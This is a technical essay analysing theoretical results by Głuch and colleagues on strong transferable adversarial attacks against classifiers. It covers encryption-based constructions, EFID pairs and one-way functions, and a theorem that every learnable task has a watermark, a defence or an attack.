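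The matter is less clear on harder tasks, because 2ε is a low threshold. The adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues still misclassified almost a fifth of the transferred examples. Good classifiers of handwritten digits have very low error rates, so this is far too many errors to defeat a strong transferable attack on that task. People can read the altered images easily, which suggests that some circuit can too, but it might need more than S_B gates.

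Undetectability is the more serious problem. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), a statistical test needed only 10 to 100 inputs to reliably recognise sets of adversarial examples from several standard attacks. A batch of 1,600 gives such a test much more data.

A simple test can detect the one-step attack on handwritten digits. Most background pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0, and the attack raises many of them to 0.25. A circuit can check for this without recognising the digit. An attacker who knows about this test can leave the background unchanged, but the definition requires the batch to pass every test of size up to S_B, including those the attacker has not thought of.

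### Naturally hard examples

A third attacker searches its labelled samples for real inputs that classifiers tend to get wrong, such as blurred photographs or animals seen from behind. Because it does not alter these inputs, no single one shows any sign of tampering.

Transferability may fail because an image that is hard for the attacker's classifier may be easy for another. Even if some inputs are so hard that every defender gets half of them wrong, the batch may fail undetectability because it contains too many of them. Głuch and colleagues make this point about their task, in which the inputs are points on a circle and the hard ones lie near the boundary between the two labels. If the attacker sent those points openly, a defender would notice how many were close to the boundary.

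With the example values, the attacker cannot avoid detection by hiding a few hard inputs among ordinary ones, even though it needs only 33 errors. Some classifier has an error rate of at most 1% and gets half of the hard inputs wrong, so hard inputs make up at most 2% of ordinary data, or an average of at most 32 per batch. Against a defender that gets everything else right, the attacker needs about 80 hard inputs to cause more than 32 errors about 95% of the time. Fewer than one ordinary batch in 1,000 contains more than 55 hard inputs. A circuit that can recognise hard inputs, perhaps because two trained classifiers disagree about them, can therefore detect the attack by counting them.

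The attack can therefore succeed only if defenders cannot recognise the hard inputs. An invented task shows that this is possible. The inputs are random 100-bit strings, and the correct label is the first bit, except for a randomly chosen 1% of all strings, whose labels are reversed. A classifier that outputs the first bit is wrong on exactly 1% of inputs, so the task is learnable.

The attacker finds exceptions by comparing each sample's label with the first bit of its string. About one sample in 100 is an exception, so a few hundred thousand samples are more than enough to find 800. The attacker then mixes these with 800 regular strings. Nothing in a string shows whether it is an exception, so every defender gets about 800 of the 1,600 wrong.

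The batch looks like any other set of random strings. A defender with 10 billion gates can read fewer than 100 million labelled samples, out of about 10³⁰ possible strings. It has almost certainly never seen any string in the batch, so all three conditions hold.

This attack uses no encryption and no one-way function. The defender fails because it lacks data, and more computation on the same samples would not help. The definition does not separate limits on data from limits on computation, since circuit size restricts both. The task is also artificial, because no small circuit can compute its correct labels. The attack by Głuch and colleagues instead uses a task with a simple rule, and encrypts the hard inputs so that defenders cannot recognise them.

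## Building such an attack from encryption

Głuch and colleagues prove that strong transferable attacks exist if a certain kind of encryption is secure. Their attacker takes inputs that every defender gets wrong too often from a simple geometric task, and uses the encryption to keep defenders from noticing how many of these inputs are in the batch.

### Computing on encrypted data

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) also lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978, and Craig Gentry published the first working scheme in 2009.

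An FHE scheme has four algorithms:

- **KeyGen** produces a public key pk and a secret key sk. Its input is a security parameter λ, and a larger λ makes the scheme harder to break.
- **Enc** uses pk to turn a bit into a ciphertext. It makes fresh random choices each time, so every message has many possible ciphertexts.
- **Eval** takes pk, a circuit C and ciphertexts of C's inputs. It returns a ciphertext of C's output.
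- **Dec** uses sk to recover the message from a ciphertext.

Decrypting Eval's output must give the same answer as running C on the original data, except with negligible probability. The length of Eval's output must not depend on the size of C. Otherwise Eval could just attach a description of C to the ciphertexts, and Dec could decrypt the data and run C on it.

The scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm that knows pk can distinguish an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 with more than a negligible advantage. Enc must therefore be random, because if it always gave the same ciphertext for 0, anyone with pk could encrypt 0 and compare the result with the ciphertext they were given.

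### Learning with Errors

A toy scheme shows how such encryption can work. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count, and the secret key is the pair (12, 37). To encrypt a 0, the key holder picks two random numbers, say 5 and 8, and computes 5 × 12 + 8 × 37 = 356, which is 56 modulo 100. Adding a small random error, say 2, gives the ciphertext (5, 8; 58).

Encrypting a 1 takes the same steps, plus adding 50. With the numbers 7 and 3 and an error of −1, the sum is 195, which is 95 modulo 100. Then 95 − 1 + 50 = 144, which is 44 modulo 100, so the ciphertext is (7, 3; 44). The key holder computes 95 again and subtracts it from 44, which gives 49 modulo 100. This is closer to 50 than to 0, so the message was 1.

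Adding the two ciphertexts gives (12, 11; 2). The key holder computes 12 × 12 + 11 × 37 = 551, which is 51 modulo 100, then subtracts 51 from 2 and gets 51 modulo 100. This again means 1, the sum of the two messages. Adding the ciphertexts required no key. Multiplication is also possible but more complicated. The errors accumulate with every operation, and once they reach 25 the result may decrypt wrongly. "Leveled" schemes therefore fix in advance how many layers of operations a circuit may have.

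Encrypting in the toy scheme requires the secret key, but the key's owner can publish a list of encryptions of 0 as a public key. Anyone can then encrypt a bit by adding up a random selection from the list and adding 50 if the bit is 1.

Recovering the secret from such a list is the Learning with Errors problem. A few ciphertexts of 0 would usually be enough to solve for the two secret numbers if there were no errors, but the usual method of eliminating unknowns combines the errors until they hide the answer. The toy key has only 10,000 possible values, so a computer can try them all, but real schemes use hundreds of secret numbers.

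Głuch and colleagues use a leveled scheme that Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan published in 2012. The scheme is secure if it is hard to estimate, even very roughly, the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points). Nobody has proved that this is hard, so the attack depends on an assumption, as nearly all cryptography does.

### Points on a circle

The underlying task is easy to learn. Each n-bit string stands for one corner of a regular polygon with 2ⁿ corners, which for large n is practically a circle. A hidden line through the centre divides the circle in half, with points labelled +1 on one side and −1 on the other.

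A learner sees random points with their labels and must find the line. If its guess is off by an angle φ, it mislabels two slices of the circle, which together contain a fraction φ/π of all points. The line must lie in the gap between the samples nearest to it. A learner that guesses the middle of this gap has an average error of about 1/(2K) after K samples, or 1% after 50.

No learner can do much better. As the line makes a half-turn, it sweeps over each sample once, so K samples divide its possible positions into K ranges. The labels reveal only which range the line is in. Within a range, the learner gives the same answer wherever the line is, and that answer can have an error of at most t only for positions that lie within 2t of each other, measured in half-turns. Over all K ranges, this gives

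Pr[ error ≤ t ] ≤ 2Kt

With 50 samples, for example, the chance of an error below 0.1% is at most 10%.

Głuch and colleagues state a stronger bound, that a learner reaches an error of 1/(2K) with probability at most 3%. This cannot be right as printed, because when K = 1, a classifier that always answers +1 has an error of exactly ½, so it always meets the target. In the proof, they treat a number of about 0.03 as if it were above 0.97. The weaker bound above is still enough for the attack.

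### Adding the encrypted half

The full task uses the same points and line, but encrypts some of the points. The random setup now chooses a key pair as well as a line. Each ordinary input contains a random point on the circle, encrypted with probability ½. Every input also contains the public key and a flag showing whether the point is encrypted, and all inputs are padded to the same length.

The label of an encrypted point is also encrypted. An answer counts as correct if it decrypts to the right label, and as an error if it does not decrypt at all.

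The labels must be encrypted because the task would otherwise be impossible to learn. A classifier that gave the unencrypted label of an encrypted point would reveal which side of the line the point is on, and the scheme's security prevents this. With unencrypted labels, every small classifier would therefore be wrong on about half of the encrypted inputs, or about a quarter of all inputs.

With encrypted labels, a learner can find the line from the clear samples and use Eval to apply its classifier to a ciphertext. The learner cannot read the encrypted label that Eval outputs, but the label is correct as often as the learner's answers in the clear. Eval only has to compare the hidden point with the ends of an interval, so a leveled scheme with few layers is enough.

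### The attack

The attacker goes through four steps:

1. It draws 900/ε labelled samples and keeps those in the clear, which are about half.
2. It fits a line that agrees with all of them. With probability at least 99.9%, this line is so close to the hidden one that it mislabels at most ε/50 of the circle.
3. For each of the q = 16/ε places in the batch, it flips a coin. On heads, it puts in a random point from the whole circle, in the clear. On tails, it picks a random point close to where its line crosses the circle and encrypts it.
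4. It sends the batch.

"Close" means within an angle of about 2πε on either side of a crossing. With two crossings, the attacker concentrates on points from a fraction of about 4ε of the circle, or 4% when ε = 1%.

The attacker only uses the public key and never runs Eval, which is there so that honest classifiers can answer encrypted inputs.

### Why defenders make too many errors

The attack succeeds if the defender makes more than 2ε × 16/ε = 32 errors. About 8/ε of the inputs are encrypted points near the line, so the defender can mislabel at most a fraction 4ε of them without exceeding this limit. These points are spread over about 4ε of the circle, so the defender must know the line precisely enough to mislabel at most 4ε × 4ε = 16ε² of the circle.

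The attacker, by contrast, only has to know the line to within a fraction of ε to find the right region. Because a learner's error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the defender needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to answer well. The attacker needs only on the order of 1/ε to mount the attack, though with that few samples it could not label its own batch accurately either.

A defender that mislabels more than 28ε² of the circle, all of it near the line, gets about 7ε of the encrypted points wrong. That is 56 errors on average, and the number will almost always exceed 32. By the bound on learners, a defender that reads K samples has a probability of at most 2K × 28ε² = 56Kε² of mislabeling less than 28ε² of the circle.

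The theorem allows the defender 1/(100ε²) gates. If each sample took up only one gate, this probability could be as high as 56%, and the attack might fail too often. But each sample contains a ciphertext and a public key, and every bit takes up an input gate. Even at 100 bits per sample, which is very low, the probability is at most 0.56%. This is well below the 10% of games that the theorem allows defenders to win.

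A defender that knows the attacker's method might try to exploit the way the encrypted points cluster around the line. It could use Eval to find the middle of the cluster under encryption and classify the points accordingly. This helps little, because the middle of the cluster is only the attacker's estimate of the line. The batch cannot contain more information about the hidden line than the 900/ε samples used to make that estimate, and for small ε those samples add very little to what the defender can collect.

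So the defenders' errors come from having too few samples, as in the earlier example of random strings with reversed labels, and not from the encryption. A defender with many times 1/ε² samples would answer almost everything correctly.

### Why defenders do not notice

In an ordinary batch, about half of the inputs are encrypted, and the unencrypted ones are spread evenly over the circle. The attacker's batch matches it exactly in both respects and differs only in what the ciphertexts contain.

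No small circuit can tell the two kinds of batch apart. Goldreich's argument about lists of samples applies here, with encrypted bits in place of samples. If a small circuit could separate the batches, it could also distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, which the scheme's security rules out.

The total advantage is at most the number of encrypted bits times the advantage for a single bit. The batch has a polynomial number of bits and the single-bit advantage is negligible, so the total is also negligible. The encryption must be secure against circuits with any fixed information built in, because the definition of the attack allows such defenders.

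### Why the task needs both halves

If all the data were unencrypted, the defender could detect the attack by counting points near the line, even with only a rough idea of where the line is. With ε = 1%, an ordinary batch of 1,600 has about 64 points in the region the attacker uses, while the attacker's batch would have about 832.

If all the data were encrypted, the attacker could still train a classifier under encryption and use it to label encrypted points, but it could not tell where the line is. Głuch and colleagues conclude that the attacker could not produce encrypted points near the line.

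That conclusion may depend on the scheme. If Eval could handle more layers of operations, the attacker could perhaps use it to learn the line and choose a nearby point, all under encryption. The resulting ciphertext would also have to look like a fresh one. The paper's claim that the two halves are crucial is only about its own construction.

### How large the attacker and the defenders are

In Theorem 2, the informal version of the result, the attacker has size roughly 1/ε and the defenders have size on the order of 1/ε². Theorem 7, the formal version, gives exact expressions. The last two columns below are calculated from these expressions and do not appear in the paper.

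| | Theorem 7 | ε = 1% | ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's size in gates | 1000/ε^1.3 | about 400,000 | about 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Largest defender in gates | 1/(100ε²) | 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| Inputs in the batch | 16/ε | 1,600 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Probability that a defender makes more than 2εq errors | at least 9/10 | at least 9/10 | at least 9/10 |

The exponent 1.3 comes from adding up the attacker's work. Reading 900/ε samples of up to 1/ε^0.1 bits takes at most 900/ε^1.1 steps, and encrypting the batch takes at most 16/ε^1.2. Together these fit within 1000/ε^1.3. A circuit of that size is also large enough to learn the task to error ε, while a circuit of size 1/ε is not.

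With ε = 1%, the result is empty. A defender with 100 gates cannot even read a batch of 1,600 inputs, and the attacker is 4,000 times larger. The defenders' bound exceeds the attacker's size only when

1/(100ε²) > 1000/ε^1.3, or ε^−0.7 > 10⁵

which means that ε must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸, or one error in 14 million. At ε = 10⁻⁹, the attack defeats circuits up to 20 times the attacker's size.

These figures only illustrate the formulas. The proof assumes that ε is small enough, relative to the security parameter, for the encryption of a whole point to fit in 1/ε^0.2 bits. At ε = 10⁻⁹ that is 63 bits, while real ciphertexts based on Learning with Errors are thousands of bits long or more. Fitting 100,000 bits would require ε = 10⁻²⁵, which would allow the attacker about 3 × 10³⁵ gates. The theorem shows that an attack can beat much larger defenders when ε is small enough, but nobody could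 carry out the attack it describes.

### A version with one correct answer

The task is artificial, since nobody needs to classify encrypted points on a circle. It also differs from ordinary classification in that each encrypted input has a huge number of correct answers, because Enc is randomized and any ciphertext of the right label counts. A defender can produce a correct answer with Eval but cannot check it without the secret key. Głuch and colleagues count this as a generative task, which their main theorem does not cover.

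In the follow-up paper, Gluch and colleagues give an attack on a true classification task, under their slightly different definition based on average error rates. The attack needs only ordinary public-key encryption, which is probably a weaker assumption than FHE because no black-box construction can build FHE from public-key encryption.

Each ordinary input in this task consists of a public key, an unencrypted bit y, and an encryption of y. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so the task is trivial to learn because a classifier can copy y. The attacker instead encrypts one random bit and shows another, chosen independently. The unencrypted bit then gives no information about the label, so a defender that was right much more than half the time would be breaking the encryption. A test that could detect when the two bits differed would also break it.

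Unlike in the attack on the circle, more samples do not help the defender, because ordinary samples always have matching bits and reveal nothing useful about decryption. The defender's errors now come from a limit on computation, as does its failure to notice the attack.

The same trick works on any classification task. If the task is to label photographs of cats and dogs, each photograph comes with a public key and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the usual one if the bit is 0 and the opposite one if it is 1. In ordinary data the bit is always 0, so an existing classifier can ignore it and remain as accurate as before. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph and attaches an encryption of a random bit. Every defender is then wrong about half the time, although the animal is as easy to recognise as before.

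## From a strong transferable attack to a cryptographic primitive

The attack on the circle starts from encryption. Głuch and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction, that any strong transferable attack yields an EFID pair. They conclude that a task with such an attack must be computationally complex. However, their EFID pair differs from Goldreich's in one respect, so the result does not yet give one-way functions.

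### The theorem

Goldreich defines EFID pairs in terms of polynomial time. The players in the attack game have fixed sizes, so Głuch and colleagues use fixed sizes in their own definition. Nisan had studied pseudorandom generators with this kind of limit in 1990. Two distributions are an (S, S′, η, δ)-EFID pair if

- circuits of size S can sample from both,
- their statistical distance is at least η, and
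- no circuit of size S′ tells them apart with an advantage greater than δ.

Theorem 8 (Theorem 3 is its informal version) is about a learning task with two properties. First, a circuit of size S_A learns the task to error ε with probability at least p. Second, the task has a strong transferable attack with parameters q, c and s, an attacker of size S_A and defenders of size up to S_B, where S_A is at most S_B. The theorem states that there is then an EFID pair with

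S = S_A, S′ = S_B, η = ½(p + c − 1 − e^(−εq/3)), δ = s/2

### The proof

The two distributions are ordinary batches and attack batches. The proof checks the three requirements in turn.

**Sampling.** Running the attacker produces an attack batch and takes at most S_A gates. Producing an ordinary batch only requires copying q samples without their labels, and the result is no longer than the attacker's output.

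**Indistinguishability.** The undetectability condition already limits the advantage of every circuit of size S_B to s/2.

**Distance.** Statistical distance allows every test, however costly, so one good test is enough to show that the distributions are far apart. The test can even use information that no defender has. Głuch and colleagues use this one:

1. Train a classifier f on labelled samples, using the circuit of size S_A.
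2. Apply f to all q inputs in the batch.
3. Compare the answers with the correct labels. Return 1 if more than 2εq are wrong, and 0 otherwise.

On an ordinary batch, the test returns 1 only if training failed, which has probability at most 1 − p, or if f happened to make unusually many errors on the batch, which has probability at most e^(−εq/3).

On an attack batch, f makes more than 2εq errors with probability at least c. This is because a defender could also train f and apply it to the batch, and the transferability condition covers every defender of size up to S_B. (S_B has to leave room for applying f as well as training it, which the theorem does not count.)

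The test's advantage is therefore at least

c − (1 − p) − e^(−εq/3) = p + c − 1 − e^(−εq/3)

For the encryption-based attack, p and c are both 0.9 and q is 16/ε, so the test returns 1 if it counts more than 32 errors. This happens for at most 10.5% of ordinary batches and at least 90% of attack batches, so the test's advantage is at least 0.795.

The theorem's bound of about 0.40 is correct, but the argument proves twice that, 0.795. The theorem includes a factor of ½ that would be right for the guessing-game measure of advantage, but the paper defines statistical distance in the usual way, which doesn't require that factor.

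The theorem requires the attack to exist for only a third of all input lengths. For a length n without an attack, the proof uses the pair from the next length that has one. If a third of all lengths have an attack in the long run, that next length is at most about 3n, so its pair is not much larger.

### When the theorem has content

Some EFID pairs in this sense are trivial. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have statistical distance 0.1, so no test of any size has an advantage above 0.1. They satisfy the definition with η = δ = 0.1, but involve no computational hardness. A pair shows a limit on computation only if η is greater than δ, because then some test does better than every small circuit.

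The table applies the theorem's formula to two attacks from the paper. For the attack in the main theorem, the table assumes the most favourable case, in which the learner always succeeds and the batch is very large.

| | Encryption-based attack | Attack in the main theorem |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.9 | 1 |
| c | 0.9 | 3/24 |
| s | negligible | 19/24 |
| Distance η | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Limit on small tests δ | negligible | 0.40 |

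The encryption-based attack gives a meaningful pair, but the attack in the main theorem does not. Even without the unnecessary factor of ½, the distance between the two distributions in the theorem's pair is only guaranteed to be 0.125. A fair coin and one that lands heads 62.5% of the time would satisfy the same conditions.

Batch size also affects η. With p = c = 0.9 and 1/ε inputs instead of 16/ε, the term e^(−εq/3) rises from 0.005 to 0.72 and η falls to 0.04. An ordinary batch of this size has only about one error on average, so the count often exceeds the threshold of two by chance.

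The theorem also needs S_A to be at most S_B. For the encryption-based attack, this holds only when ε is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Even then, we learn nothing new by applying the theorem to that attack, since secure encryption already implies one-way functions. The theorem would matter for an attack found without using cryptography.

Building a pseudorandom generator from the pair also requires s to be very small. Goldreich's construction first replaces single batches with long lists of batches, and each additional batch may increase a small test's advantage by s/2. If s is 0.02, the upper bound on that advantage after 100 batches is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which every test satisfies. If s is negligible, the bound remains negligible for any polynomial number of batches.

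### Why one-way functions do not follow yet

Goldreich constructs a pseudorandom generator by feeding random bits to the samplers of an EFID pair. This works because his samplers need only random bits.

The samplers in Theorem 8 also need labelled samples of the task. If the task is to label photographs of cats and dogs, the attacker needs a supply of photographs with correct labels, and a generator cannot make these from a seed. Complexity theorists call such a supply an oracle. Głuch and colleagues write that it is unclear whether their EFID pairs imply pseudorandom generators, because the standard construction does not automatically carry over to samplers with an oracle.

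They also note that the test in their proof needs the correct labels to count errors, so there may be no circuit of any given size that can carry it out. The test can require a lot of computation without this being a problem, as the brute-force test for a pseudorandom generator does, but the brute-force test needs only the string and a description of the generator. Counting errors requires labels that are not part of the batch, and the batch may not determine them.

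### An attack that relies on scarce data

An invented example shows that this gap is real. It uses a set of points that Głuch and colleagues introduce for another proof.

There are N = 100d² points, and an ordinary input is one of them chosen at random. The random draw of the task makes d points positive, with label 1, and gives the rest label 0. Let d = 10¹², so N = 10²⁶. As before, ε is 1% and a batch has 1,600 inputs.

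The task is easy to learn. A classifier that always answers 0 is wrong on only one input in 100 trillion.

The attacker reads 200dq = 3.2 × 10¹⁷ labelled samples. One sample in 100d is positive, so it finds about 3,200 positives and keeps 1,600 of them. For each place in the batch, it flips a coin and puts in either one of these positives or a new random point.

Suppose a defender reads K samples. The probability that these samples include any given point in the batch is at most K/N, so the probability that they include at least one of the 1,600 points is at most Kq/N. If K is N/(100q), or 6.25 × 10²⁰, this bound is 1%. Such a defender reads almost 2,000 times as many samples as the attacker.

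In the other 99% of games, the defender has never seen any of the points in the batch. The positives are a random set, so an unseen positive looks like any other random point, and the whole batch looks like 1,600 random points. The correct labels are then effectively the attacker's coin flips, so the defender gets about 800 of them wrong whatever it answers.

All the conditions hold, with c about 0.99 and s about 0.02, even against a defender with unlimited computing power, as long as it reads at most K samples.

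The sizes also meet the theorem's requirement. A sample takes 88 bits, so a defender needs about 5.5 × 10²² gates to read K of them. The attacker can scan its samples for positives with a few gates per bit, about 10²⁰ gates in total. The defenders can therefore be several hundred times larger than the attacker.

Theorem 8 gives an EFID pair with statistical distance 0.49 that small tests can distinguish with advantage at most 0.01, but the example uses no computational hardness. A circuit of about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ gates, far fewer than the attacker has, could label a whole batch correctly from a built-in list of the positives. The defenders fail because they must be designed before the positives are drawn and cannot read enough samples afterwards to learn which points are positive.

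This makes the example stronger than the earlier one with random 100-bit strings, where no small circuit could compute the correct labels. Here every player has enough compute for the correct labels, and only data is scarce.

The attacker is not a one-way function either. It maps a list of samples and some coin flips to a batch. Given a batch, anyone can quickly make up a list of samples that would have produced it, by labelling some of its points as positive and adding other random points with label 0.

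### A fixed task or a new one each time

Goldreich's theorem applies to distributions that an algorithm can sample without an oracle. Neither of the two obvious ways to remove the oracle from the example produces an EFID pair in his sense.

If the sampler drew a new set of positives for every batch, half of an attack batch would come from a random set that is never used again. The attack batch would then be 1,600 random points, just like an ordinary batch. No test could tell the two apart, because their distributions would be almost the same. They would therefore not meet the requirement that they be far apart.

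Alternatively, the designer could choose one set of positives and build it into the sampler. The distributions are then far apart, because about half of the points in an attack batch are in the set and almost none in an ordinary batch are. But a test can have the same set built in and look up 20 points from the batch, which takes fewer than 10¹⁶ gates, so the indistinguishability requirement fails. Tests too small to contain the set might still be unable to tell the distributions apart, but the sampler contains the set too, so it needs more computation than those tests. Such a sampler is of little use in cryptography, where honest users must be able to run the computation and attackers with much larger computers must still fail.

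The proof of Theorem 8 uses both versions. It shows that the distributions are far apart for a fixed task whose labels the test knows, and that they are indistinguishable on average over random tasks when the test knows the task only through samples. Both statements are true, but they describe the same pair of distributions only if the definition includes the oracle.

The conclusion that a task with a strong transferable attack must be computationally complex therefore needs a qualification. Such a task must be hard for defenders limited to a certain number of samples and gates, but it may be hard only because of the limit on samples.

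The same applies to a suggestion about large models at the end of Głuch and colleagues' paper. They expect attacks to transfer more easily between larger models if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, and suggest that this would be a sign that the models are solving computationally harder problems. But their theorem is about strong transferable attacks, and the usual experiments measure ordinary transfer. Even with a strong attack, showing that the problems are computationally harder would also require evidence that more data would not help the defenders.

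### Conditions that would close the gap

Two additional conditions appear to be enough to obtain one-way functions:

- **A short description.** A random seed of m bits determines the whole task, and an efficient algorithm that knows the seed can draw labelled samples. Here m is polynomial in the length of an input.
- **Defenders of every polynomial size.** One polynomial-size attacker succeeds against all of them, with a negligible s.

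The argument for this is an unrefereed sketch that comes from neither Głuch and colleagues nor the follow-up paper. It replaces the batches with longer strings that contain their own labelled samples. To draw a string, the sampler picks a random seed, uses it to produce a long list T of labelled samples, and adds one batch. In the first distribution the batch is ordinary, and in the second it comes from the attacker, which gets separate samples from the same seed. The sampler makes everything from random bits, so it no longer needs an oracle.

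No polynomial-size test can separate the two distributions, because such a test would be a defender that treats T as its own samples and detects the attack, which the second condition rules out.

The remaining step is to show that the distributions are far apart. A test with unlimited computing power can compute the probability of every possible seed given T, sample a seed according to these probabilities, and count errors using that seed's labels in place of the correct ones. This works if the batch reveals almost nothing about the true seed beyond what T reveals, because the sampled seed then matches the batch as well as the true one does.

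A long enough list T guarantees this. The seed has only m bits, so no number of samples can reveal more than m bits of information about it. Suppose we divide the samples into k blocks, each large enough to supply the attacker or an ordinary batch. Each block adds no more information about the seed than the one before it, so the last block adds at most m/k bits to what the others have revealed.

Let T be the first k − 1 blocks, and let the batch come from the last. With k = 1,000m, the batch adds at most a thousandth of a bit. By a standard inequality due to Pinsker, replacing the true seed with the chosen one then changes the probability of any outcome by less than 0.02. The statistical distance is therefore at least

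p + c − 1 − e^(−εq/3) − 0.04

With the values of the encryption-based attack (p = c = 0.9 and q = 16/ε), this is about 0.75. The two distributions then form an EFID pair in Goldreich's sense, and pseudorandom generators and one-way functions follow. (His definitions also require a single algorithm for all input lengths, so the attacker must be one algorithm and not a separate circuit for each length.)

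Neither condition can simply be dropped. In the example with a trillion positives, the description is short compared with the size of the defenders. But a defender with enough samples would find nearly all the positives, so the attack does not succeed against defenders of every polynomial size.

The earlier example of random strings with reversed labels has the opposite weakness. If the strings have n bits, a polynomial-size attacker can find exceptions that no polynomial-size defender can recognise, but describing which of the 2ⁿ strings are exceptions takes exponentially many bits. Both attacks exist without any unproven assumption, so neither can imply one-way functions by itself. Otherwise, its existence would prove that one-way functions exist and therefore that P ≠ NP.

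### One-way functions are also enough for an attack

The example with random strings can be changed to have a short description, but this requires a pseudorandom function. Such a function has a short secret key, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish its values from those of a truly random function, even if the algorithm can request values at inputs of its choice. One-way functions can be used to build pseudorandom generators, which can be used to build pseudorandom functions. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses these constructions to show that, if one-way functions exist, small circuits can compute some functions that no efficient algorithm can learn.

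The modified task again labels random strings by their first bit, with a few exceptions. A string is now an exception if the pseudorandom function's output for it begins with seven zeros, as it does for about one string in 128. The key determines all the exceptions, so the task has a short description, and anyone with the key can produce labelled samples. A classifier that outputs the first bit has an error rate of about 0.8%.

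The attack works as before, and the attacker needs about 100,000 samples to find its 800 exceptions.

If the exceptions were truly random, every polynomial-size defender would get about half of the batch wrong and fail to notice the attack. If some defender did noticeably better against the pseudorandom exceptions, we could efficiently tell the pseudorandom function from a random one by playing the whole game and checking the result, which would contradict the definition of a pseudorandom function.

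If both this argument and the previous sketch are right, strong transferable attacks on tasks with short descriptions exist exactly when one-way functions do, provided the attacks must succeed against every polynomial-size defender. Such attacks would then need only one-way functions, which are probably a weaker assumption than the public-key encryption that Gluch and colleagues need for the known attacks. Their method, however, can add an attack to any classification task.

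Related results have similar conditions. Degwekar and colleagues obtain one-way functions from tasks where an efficient robust classifier exists but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn one. Requiring that an efficient classifier exist limits how complicated the correct labels can be, much as the short description does here.

*Equivalence Between Average-Case Hardness of Learning and Cryptography for Mixed Quantum States* (2026) proves that learning from quantum data is hard on average exactly when a certain quantum relative of one-way functions exists. With this primitive, checking a solution may be infeasible. The paper also collects earlier results that separate it from the version with efficient checking. The error-counting test of Theorem 8 raises a similar issue, because there may be no efficient way to check a batch's labels.

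It is hard to show that a natural task such as labelling photographs has a short description, because nobody has a short program that draws real photographs together with their correct labels. An image generator can produce pictures from a seed, but its pictures define a new task, and an attack on real photographs might not work there. Someone who found a strong transferable attack on photographs would therefore still have to rule out a shortage of data as the reason it works before claiming a new source of cryptography.

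## Watermark, defence or attack: when a defence must exist

In their main theorem, Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a backdoor-based watermark, an adversarial defence or a strong transferable attack. A task with no such watermark and no strong transferable attack must therefore have a defence.

### Watermarks and defences

A backdoor-based watermark helps the owner of a classifier recognise stolen copies. The owner trains a classifier f that gives wrong answers on some secretly chosen inputs, and later sends those inputs to a suspect service. A copy of f will get them wrong, while an independently trained model should get them right.

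In the formal version, the owner plays the attacker. It computes both f and a batch of q inputs. The defender is a thief who receives f and the batch and returns answers. A watermark must meet four conditions:

- Correctness: f mislabels at most a fraction ε of ordinary data, with probability at least l.
- Uniqueness: some circuit as large as the owner answers the batch with an error rate of at most 2ε, with probability at least c. This circuit stands for a model trained from scratch.
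- Unremovability: every thief of size at most S_B achieves such a low error rate with probability at most s.
- Undetectability: no thief of that size can tell the batch from ordinary data with an advantage above s/2, even by examining f.

The thief must have fewer gates than the owner, since otherwise it could ignore f and train its own model. A strong transferable attack, by contrast, makes even a defender with as many gates as the attacker commit too many errors.

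In an adversarial defence, the defender first learns a classifier f with error rate at most ε and shows it to the attacker. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs, and the defender decides whether to raise an alarm. An ordinary batch must pass without an alarm with probability at least c. For every attacker of size at most S_A, the probability that f makes more than 7εq errors and the defender raises no alarm must be at most s. The defender doesn't have to label the attacker's inputs correctly if it detects the attack.

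The threshold here is 7ε rather than 2ε, so a task could have both a defence and a strong attack if the attack causes error rates between 2ε and 7ε.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5 is the formal version of Theorem 1. Its guarantees depend on a size S, which can be any function of the input length.

| | Attacker's size | Defender's size | Guaranteed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | below about √S / log S | f is accurate: at least 10/24. A model trained from scratch succeeds: at least 21/24. A thief succeeds: at most 19/24. |
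| Defence | below about √S / log S | on the order of S | f is accurate: at least 47/48. An ordinary batch passes: at least 13/24. A harmful batch passes: at most 11/24. |
| Attack | S | S | A defender makes too many errors: at least 3/24. Undetectability parameter s: 19/24. |

These guarantees are weak. The defence may raise a false alarm on 46% of ordinary batches and miss 46% of harmful ones. Flipping a coin would make each error 50% of the time.

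The two versions of the theorem also differ in how large a circuit they allow for learning the task. Theorem 1 allows size S, while Theorem 5 allows only about √S / log S gates. The proof needs the smaller limit because learning the task has to be a possible move in the game described below.

The theorem treats each input length separately. Since every length has a watermark, a defence or an attack, one of the three must exist for at least a third of all lengths in the long run.

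### A game between circuits

The proof turns the problem into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player chooses a circuit of at most about √S / log S gates. The attacker's circuit produces a classifier f and a batch of inputs. The defender's circuit receives f and, depending on a coin flip, either that batch or an ordinary one. It then answers each input and may raise an alarm.

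The defender wins the round in any of these cases:

- f has an error rate above ε on ordinary data.
- The batch came from the attacker, and the defender raises an alarm or has an error rate of at most 2ε.
- The batch was ordinary, and the defender has an error rate of at most 2ε and raises no alarm.

Both players may use mixed strategies, meaning they choose their circuits at random. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the game has a value v such that the defender has a mixed strategy that wins with probability at least v against every attacker, and the attacker has one that limits every defender to a winning probability of at most v.

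These mixed strategies may be too large to use. The number of circuits grows exponentially with their size, and an optimal strategy could spread its choices over all of them. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a short list is almost as good. If the opponent has N possible circuits, a player can choose uniformly from a list of k circuits and lose at most η compared with the optimal strategy, as long as

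k > ln(N) / (2η²)

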